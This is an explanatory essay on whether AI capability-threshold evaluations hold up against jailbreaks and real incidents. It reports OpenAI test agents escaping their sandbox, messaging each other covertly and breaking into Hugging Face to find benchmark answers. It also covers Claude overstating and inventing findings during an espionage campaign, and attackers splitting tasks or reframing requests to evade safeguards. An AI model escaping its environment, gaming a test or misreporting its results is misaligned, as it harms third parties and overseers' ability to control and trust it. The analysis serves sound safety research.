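A jailbreak gets past a model's refusals and filters, but it doesn't make the model more capable, as training, tools and extra computation can. If a developer has properly tested a version that doesn't refuse requests and found it below the threshold, the jailbroken model is below the threshold too. A successful jailbreak is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think the model's below-threshold result was wrong.

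A recent UK AISI test measured the hacking skill of three OpenAI models separately from their safeguards, which were turned off. The models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because Sol failed with its safeguards off, even a perfect jailbreak would have given an attacker only the same model that failed.

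UK AISI noted that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. An attacker would need these as well as the jailbreak. A long prompt might both get past the refusals and supply technical information that the model lacked, but then the new ability comes from the information. Users can also combine several models that developers have tested only one at a time. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this danger, *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models*, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt.

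Jailbreaks matter if the model scored low because it refused to answer, if it is above the threshold and its release depends on safeguards, or if a below-threshold model can help with the harm in question.

### When refusals lower the score

The clearest case is the released version of gpt-oss, which scored zero on Gryphon, OpenAI's test of long questions about making biological threats, because it refused to answer. That score didn't measure its knowledge, and a successful jailbreak would have shown that the model wasn't harmless in biology.

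Partial refusal is harder to spot. If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is

Measured score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

A model that answers 45% of the questions and gets 70% of those right scores 31.5%. Its true score could be anywhere from 31.5%, if it knew none of the answers it withheld, to 86.5%, if it knew them all. A threshold of 50% would fall inside that range, so the test would not show whether the model's true score is above or below it.

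Refusals made it hard to measure what Claude Opus 4 knew in SecureBio's test of practical molecular biology. An unreleased model scored 56.2%, the highest of any model that answered more than half the questions. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test. Counting refusals as errors would have kept its score below 50%, however much it knew. Its score on the answered questions isn't a fair measure either, because the ones it refused may have been harder.

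Refusals don't distort every test. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss refused often only on the Gryphon questions, since most of their other biology tests used harmless stand-ins. In cybersecurity, o3 refused 0.7% of the time, so they tested the ordinary version. For biology, they used a refusal-free o3 and treated its scores as a rough upper bound on what someone could get from the real product through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. When they had no refusal-free version of a competitor's model, they used jailbreaks and resampled until it answered.

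A reader of a system card can check whether refusals lowered a score by looking for the refusal rate beside it, or for a statement that the testers used a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the card gives neither, a low score on openly dangerous questions is very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### How often safeguards fail

The case for releasing a model above a threshold depends on its safeguards, so a jailbreak can invalidate that case. On Zero Energy, a simulated network, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in computation, so the price would deter few attackers. But the network had no human defenders, who might have noticed the attack.

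Filters can make jailbreaks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic tested classifiers, separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs, against 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Kumari reports in *Explained*, an article for Business Standard, that the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, which means about 440 prompts still worked.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures how likely a single attempt is to get forbidden help from a model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the likelihood was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

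An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed about half the time. So a safeguard that blocks 98.6% of attempts may stop a much smaller share of attackers, and the risk a release adds depends on that share. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. However, repeated suspicious requests from one account also give the company more chances to notice the attacker.

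The assumption of independence is also badly wrong. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models over 12 days, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If every message had had that chance, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. People sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill must explain part of the difference. An average break rate therefore makes safeguards look stronger against an expert, and weaker against a novice, than they are. Break rates also varied by model, from 0.3% to 11.4%.

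### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

A serious attack usually requires help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works repeatedly is much more useful to an attacker than a prompt that works once. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, set out to measure how hard such jailbreaks are to find.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyber. FAR.AI's researchers built a tool that combines known techniques into new attacks. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts against each of four models, and estimated what the search would cost someone using the same tool. The counts below are from the group's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

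| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

For cyber alone, the cost for Grok was $24. Expertise made a large difference here too, as about 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the guided ones.

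The zeros are good results, but they have limits. If 1,500 attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 0.2%, but a determined attacker needs only one that works. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had warned that its test did not certify the model as secure, that it had tried only a representative set of attacks, and that its headline prices assumed a low-effort attacker. Even as a minimum, $14,200 is a modest sum for a criminal group, let alone a state. Safeguards that strong should deter casual misuse, but they aren't enough on their own to justify releasing a model with a Critical capability.

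FAR.AI argues that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will try another, so everyone's security depends heavily on the available frontier models with the weakest safeguards. This is persuasive for any task that the less protected model can do. But breaking Grok 4.5 for $58 doesn't necessarily give an attacker what breaking Fable 5 would. The leaderboard ranks models by their safeguards, and two models with equally weak safeguards can differ greatly in capability. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, raised a related objection, telling WIRED that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because not all jailbreaks are equally severe.

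### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using them. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the government had claimed a jailbreak risk and that Anthropic disputed its severity, calling the flaw a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

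The dispute was therefore about the barrier, not a new finding that the models were more capable than Anthropic had thought. The two sides don't seem to have had a common way to discuss how serious the flaw was. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" but offering no further details (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

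When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that the model's cyber classifiers have a wider "safety margin" than those on earlier models, so they block many requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. They should stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic would rather let it find flaws that those models can also find, because defenders gain more from fixing such flaws than attackers gain from hearing about them. But because the margin is wide, the classifiers still block a large share of this lower-risk work.

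### Rating a single jailbreak

Anthropic also published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, partly so that companies and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a very similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes them as follows.

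| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
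| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, and limits how far the other scores can move the rating up or down. Under the framework, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is not a serious cyber risk, even if it is public, easy to use and effective against many targets.

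This is the marginal-risk argument applied to one flaw instead of a whole release. Capability gain corresponds roughly to uplift, and the two "ease" scores relate to how many people will try. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, and other models will help with it, so the capability gain is zero unless the model's attack is better than what that person could buy.

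The baseline for judging a jailbreak's capability gain moves as models and tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero because every scanner detects it. Under Anthropic's draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring at once. Assessors may never lower a final rating, but they may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because two jailbreaks are worse in combination.

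The framework's main use is deciding which flaw to fix first, and a moving baseline is sensible for that. But here too it can hide a growing overall danger. If assessors count what attackers can already get from one company's jailbroken model, that company's weak safeguards could lower the rating of a jailbreak at another company.

The capability-gain scale also compares the jailbroken model with existing tools for a score of 0, but with the same model without its safeguards for a score of 3. A jailbreak of a weak model could qualify for both scores, because it might remove every safeguard and still offer nothing new. The final version would benefit from a precise rule that puts the comparison with existing tools first, since otherwise a complete jailbreak of a harmless model could get the top score. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework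 before then. Version 1.0 covers only cyber, so it couldn't yet be used to rate a jailbreak that gave help with a pathogen.

### Harm below the threshold

The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful. For example, a website flooded with traffic goes down even if the attacker could have done it another way. The Forum expects companies to deal with such flaws through their usual policies.

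Models below a capability threshold can also help with lesser harms, such as fraud or ordinary malware, and refusals may be the main thing that stops them. Developers don't have to prove that those refusals hold up against a determined attacker, so the refusals may be much easier to get past than Astra's. Weak resistance to jailbreaks is common. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested the safety of 39 models in normal use and then under jailbreak attack, and all of them did worse under attack.

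Some of these harms take very little skill. If a company connects a model to its customer records, an attacker who jailbreaks the model may be able to extract those records, even if the model is bad at hacking. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique. Those consequences depend on what the business lets the model access, which tests for dangerous capabilities can't measure. Most of the remedies are also up to the business, which can restrict the data and tools available to the model and require a person to approve sensitive actions.

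## Whether test scores predict harm in the world

Developers test models on proxy tasks to predict what people could do with the models. Even a test that reveals everything a model can do may predict harm poorly. A model with high scores may give people little practical help, a possibility researchers have studied in controlled trials. A model rated below a threshold may still contribute to serious damage, and most of the evidence on this comes from incidents that AI companies have reported about their own models.

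### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

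The tasks used a harmless laboratory virus to model reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

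Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The result doesn't suggest that AI helped, but it is also very weak evidence that AI didn't. Only nine people finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's relative success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

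Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Far fewer participants succeeded, so the trial could easily miss a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, or 73% if AI had tripled the odds.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks to make the analysis more sensitive. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval runs from a moderate loss to more than a doubling. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%, which is a reason to suspect some uplift but doesn't establish it.

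AI seemed to help most with getting started. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more heavily didn't do better at growing cells.

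OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021. A control group without AI comes close to that baseline. The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3 protections as a precaution. The trial makes it unlikely that Opus 4 and the other models transformed what an average beginner could do in eight weeks. It doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary, because doubling the success rate would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

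The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. But participants had only four hours of AI training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Someone more skilled with AI might have got more help from the same models, and models have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

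### Much larger gains on a computer

Novices did far better with AI than without it when the tasks were on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 13 hours to work on hard biology problems. Novices using models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

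In one part of the study, ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. In the other, 47 different people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding problems. Each usually did one task, either with AI or without it.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices were as capable as experts. A few participants also found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they had been assigned to use AI. These flaws make the exact figure uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

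The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability. Novices seem to have benefited much less when they took the advice into a laboratory. The two studies measured different things, so we can't subtract one result from the other. But they used similar models, and the laboratory study could not establish any gain, while the other found a large one.

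The contrast is especially striking in virology. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions. Hong and colleagues used the same test to help choose the models for their trial. A model can therefore give expert-level answers about laboratory problems without making a beginner much more likely to solve them in the lab.

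This suggests that written tests overstate the danger from novices, which gives some support to releasing a model that scores low on them. A model that can't answer the questions will probably be little use in the laboratory. But neither study was designed to compare weak models with strong ones. In the laboratory trial, AI seemed to help people begin tasks and work through the early steps. That may take less knowledge than an expert-level test demands, so a weaker model might offer much of the same help.

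### Espionage with Claude Code

In cybersecurity, a model can act on a target directly, so fewer steps separate its output from the result. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a few successful intrusions.

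The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences, and split the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The times below come from Anthropic's examples.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and started the attacks |
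| Getting in | Scanned systems, found flaws, and wrote and tested attack code (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through a network | Collected login details and worked out where they could be used | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

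If people would otherwise have done all of Claude's share of the work by hand, the same team could have run five to ten times as many attacks with its help. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

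Anthropic doesn't identify the version of Claude in its report or give a cyber rating for it, so the campaign can't count as a case in which a below-threshold result failed to predict harm. Anthropic says in its shorter announcement that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The tests had therefore detected the rising ability, but Anthropic was struck by how quickly attackers used it at scale.

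OpenAI rated its leading models below High in cyber that autumn. Anthropic thought the campaign probably reflected what attackers could do with frontier models generally. If so, a model below High could have done much of this work, since a person still approved the main steps and the attack was not fully automated. But this compares models from different companies, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's models could have done the same.

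Outsiders have good reasons to treat the account with caution. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish technical traces that other defenders could look for. It based its estimate of Claude's share of the work on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but gave no detailed calculation. The attackers also relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, so Claude may mainly have saved a capable group some labour. Anthropic partly agrees, saying the attackers' advance lay in combining common tools. But saving labour can be dangerous if a shortage of skilled people was limiting the number of attacks.

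Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later attacks, with technical traces for some of them. In one case, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. The cyber cases all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

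Recorded misuse was therefore concentrated in the less capable models, so a ranking by test score would have been a poor guide to where it took place. This doesn't mean that those models are inherently more dangerous. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, late in the period the report covers, and Mythos was never generally available. The safeguards on both may also have driven attackers elsewhere.

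### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is a more direct test of a rating, because OpenAI had published one for a model that was involved. In its GPT-5.6 system card, dated 9 July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical in cyber. It reported that Sol could find flaws and build parts of an exploit, but had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. The day before, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests had begun reaching the internet, a step in their break-in at Hugging Face.

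According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. They had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. They used this server to leave messages for one another and exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get out.

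The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the improvised message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a specially made data file that caused Hugging Face's systems to reveal confidential information, and others found a way to run their own commands there. The agents went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and used accounts and applications on other companies' services.

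The agents found several unknown flaws by themselves, but in a much narrower range of software than OpenAI's Critical definition requires. A model can also meet that definition by carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The incident closely resembles this second case, because the agents' goal was to solve test problems and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident showed that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments".

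This still doesn't show that Sol should have been rated Critical. The main attacker was an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to Sol, that OpenAI had trained to persist and work with other agents. OpenAI credits the new flaws either to that model or to agents it doesn't identify. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had already worked out, ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, but the system denied it wider access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data. Sol's part was serious, but it is consistent with a rating for a model that could carry out parts of an attack but not all of it.

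The number of agents matters too, because they shared what they found. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 5% chance of making any given one. A single agent has a 1 in 8,000 chance of making all three. If 100 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is about 1.2%. If they share every discovery, the group has about a 98% chance of having all three. These figures are invented and assume the agents' chances are independent, but they show how a group could succeed even if each agent, tested alone, is correctly judged too weak.

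OpenAI had partly allowed for this kind of error. When it previewed Sol, it reported that the model hadn't produced a complete working exploit for the Chromium or Firefox browsers under the conditions tested. It added that benchmark thresholds couldn't account for every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for Sol's stronger safeguards and phased release.

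Those safeguards were not fully in place during the incident because OpenAI was trying to measure the models' full ability. It ran the models without the classifiers that protect its products, and let some of them reason far more than customers can. In later experiments, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's products made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. This makes accidental attacks during ordinary use less worrying, but it is weaker evidence about malicious users, who would want an attack and could write different instructions.

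The test itself also pushed the agents towards misbehaviour. ExploitGym's 898 problems included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board. Most users won't set hundreds of agents an impossible task, but some will leave agents working on problems that the agents can't solve by permitted means.

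The agents didn't try to cause as much damage as they could. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). An attacker with the same access might have deleted data or tampered with software that other companies download, so the limited damage is poor evidence that the agents weren't capable of more.

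Outside checks on this account are also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had gained administrator access to Artifactory in June. On 6 July, three days before the date on Sol's system card, OpenAI reported the flaw behind that access to Artifactory's maker. OpenAI doesn't attribute the flaw's discovery to Sol, but the discovery was a warning from real systems that agents under test could do more than their assigned problems measured.

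### Suspected biological misuse of Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published such evidence from its own platform.

| Research | Models named | Claude's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | None | A classifier blocked help with the grant application, but Claude later helped to edit research documents |
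| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Study planning, data analysis and editing |
| Immune evasion in the group of viruses that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, with painkilling and paralysing targets | None | Help with building the catalogue and a system for improving the molecules |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | None | Help with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

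In its account of these cases, Anthropic gives no formal threshold rating for the three models it names. It says tests placed older models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

The influenza case is the best comparison of ability with actual use. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Classifiers on the stronger models had blocked this kind of work. Anthropic considers the two models unable to do expert-level biology and judged that they gave mainly clerical help with planning and analysis. If that is right, their limited ability predicted limited uplift. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it had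 no similar researcher working without Claude to compare against.

Opus 5 did much more in much less time. It drafted the hypothesis, experiments, doses and statistical plans for the poxvirus application. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. But making a virus takes far more than writing an application, and a specialist could have written one without AI.

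All these users were working scientists, so a threshold based on help for novices was the wrong one for judging the risk they posed. The relevant measure is how much a model adds to what a trained team with a laboratory can already do. Trials with novices can't measure that, and neither study of novices gives a reason to expect experts to have as much trouble using a model's abilities, since experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

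Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant to cause harm. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and specific agents, so other specialists can't easily judge whether his stronger description is justified.

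The published details support a narrower conclusion, that scientists doing potentially dangerous work want these models and go to some trouble to get them. In the chikungunya case, the operator of a reselling service regained access within days of a ban and built a system that sent sensitive requests to more permissive models. But when Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude.

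### Below the top threshold or below all of them

GPT-5.6 Sol reached the High threshold but not Critical, so OpenAI had never treated it as safe to release without strong protections. Sol's part in the break-in is therefore evidence about models between High and Critical, and about what happens when a developer turns the safeguards off, but it isn't evidence that models below High are dangerous.

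An incident would show that a below-High result had failed only if the developer had rated the model below its lowest threshold before release, the model had given help that the attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere, and that help had led to harm on the scale the threshold is meant to prevent. None of these incidents meets all three conditions. The espionage campaign and the influenza research may have involved models below such a threshold, but Anthropic's accounts don't give the models' ratings, and neither account describes mass harm.

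Lesser or different harms are much easier to find. Anthropic reports that a company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. In another case, a group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. Fraud and conventional weapons fall outside OpenAI's High and Critical levels, so a model could score below those levels on every test and still be useful for both.

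The lack of a known catastrophe is also weak evidence that below-threshold ratings are right. If models rated below High had doubled the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack from 1% to 2%, the chance of two years without an attack would have fallen only from about 98% to 96%, so two years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the risk had doubled.

Data theft and fraud happen often enough for incident records to be more informative. If companies stated which model an attacker had used, how they had rated it beforehand and what the model contributed to the attack, outsiders could start to compare ratings with damage. Anthropic names the model in only two of its five biology cases, and its report on the 2025 espionage campaign gives neither the model's version nor its rating.

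## How the remaining risk is argued about after release

A below-threshold result reflects the testing methods available before release, and more evidence emerges afterwards. Defenders of the result point out that no model has yet caused a catastrophe and that most of the misuse companies report is small in scale. Critics argue that some misuse may have gone unnoticed, and that new scaffolds and training methods elicit more capability from a model than its developer did.

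A new test that finds a dangerous ability can overturn the verdict, while another test that finds nothing makes the verdict only a little more likely to be right. Misuse is reported only if someone is looking for it. If people seriously misuse a hosted model five times in a year and the company has a 20% chance of noticing each case, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will notice none of them (0.8^5 = 0.33). The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it would probably notice none, however many there were.

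### What a quiet year can show

Suppose today's models would cause one catastrophe every ten years on average. About 90% of years would still be quiet, so one quiet year is almost no evidence that the true rate is lower. A longer record helps, but slowly:

| Chance of a catastrophe each year | No catastrophe in 1 year | No catastrophe in 3 years | No catastrophe in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
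| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A few quiet years are enough to make the figure in the first row unlikely, but rejecting a 10% yearly chance at the usual 5% significance level would take 29 quiet years. Someone who starts out thinking that yearly chances of 10% and 1% are equally likely should still think, after three quiet years, that the 10% figure has a 43% chance of being right.

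The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that a new model is safe, because the years before its release are evidence about weaker models. Even a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have a 97% chance of causing none in its first three months.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It adds that analysts can't assign probabilities to the many possible catastrophes they haven't thought of. The paper proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. This could help testers choose better proxy tasks, although a vivid scenario isn't evidence that anyone will attempt it.

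Sceptics of AI-enabled terrorism can point to the scarcity of incidents so far, but their better argument is an explanation for it. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technology to sophisticated innovations. If few of them try to use AI for a complex weapon, the added risk may be low even when the model would give real help. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the think tank CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with much of it in propaganda and recruitment.

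But this reason could stop applying as open models, which are already cheap and accessible, get more reliable. The West Point article traces modern terrorism partly to the invention of dynamite in 1867, so terrorists do adopt new technology when it suits them.

If the change is cumulative, much of the harm may also come from attacks that developers' thresholds don't cover. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional terrorism about the same priority as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A model's low score in biology is no evidence of how much it would help someone plan a bombing.

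### Who can still act

If problems emerge after release, a company that hosts its model can close accounts, tighten filters, limit some abilities to approved customers or withdraw the model, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events, asked whether a government would restrict the release of an AI system. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it reports that the US order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 didn't count because both models had already been released. Some forecasters argued that governments typically regulate how people deploy and use models and don't stop a release beforehand. If they are right, government action will often come too late for an open-weight model.

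Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo everything, because people may already have trained other models on its outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a frontier model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for such training. In an internal test, automated attacks recovered this reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. A company can evidently improve a hosted product a great deal after its first release, but anyone who had already collected the reasoning would still have it.

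The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this for downloaded copies. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, computer scientist Stephen Casper said that searching Hugging Face with the right keywords turns up 15,000 uncensored models. He said that fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. An open-weight model judged to be below the threshold therefore has to stay below it under every technique that anyone invents while the model is still worth using.

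That period may be fairly short for a general model, because attackers will usually move to a better open model when one appears. But its developer doesn't control when that happens, and a model specially trained in one dangerous field might remain the best choice for years.

Some writers find it reassuring that closed models are ahead of open ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead at about six months and argues that, if closed models are under control, their developers will have that long to warn everyone and prepare before open models become dangerous. This argument is about AI systems taking over, and the essay treats human misuse as the more troubling risk. Because the lead gives warning only of abilities that closed models have already shown, there would be no warning if someone found a technique that brings out an unexpected ability in an open model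 already on thousands of computers.

### What to assume before publishing weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals almost immediately and that people with specialist data will fine-tune it. The developer should also expect better scaffolds, stronger teacher models and cheaper computation. The hard part is deciding how much added capability to allow for from all of these combined.

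A developer could roughly estimate how much new testing methods will raise a model's score by retesting its older models. Suppose a model it published two years ago scored 20% on a test then and scores 38% with the best current methods, a gain of 18 points. If the developer considers 50% dangerous, it would publish a new model's weights only if the model scored below 32%, which leaves room for a similar gain. A model that scored 40% could still fall below the threshold for a hosted release, where the company can keep testing the model and change its safeguards.

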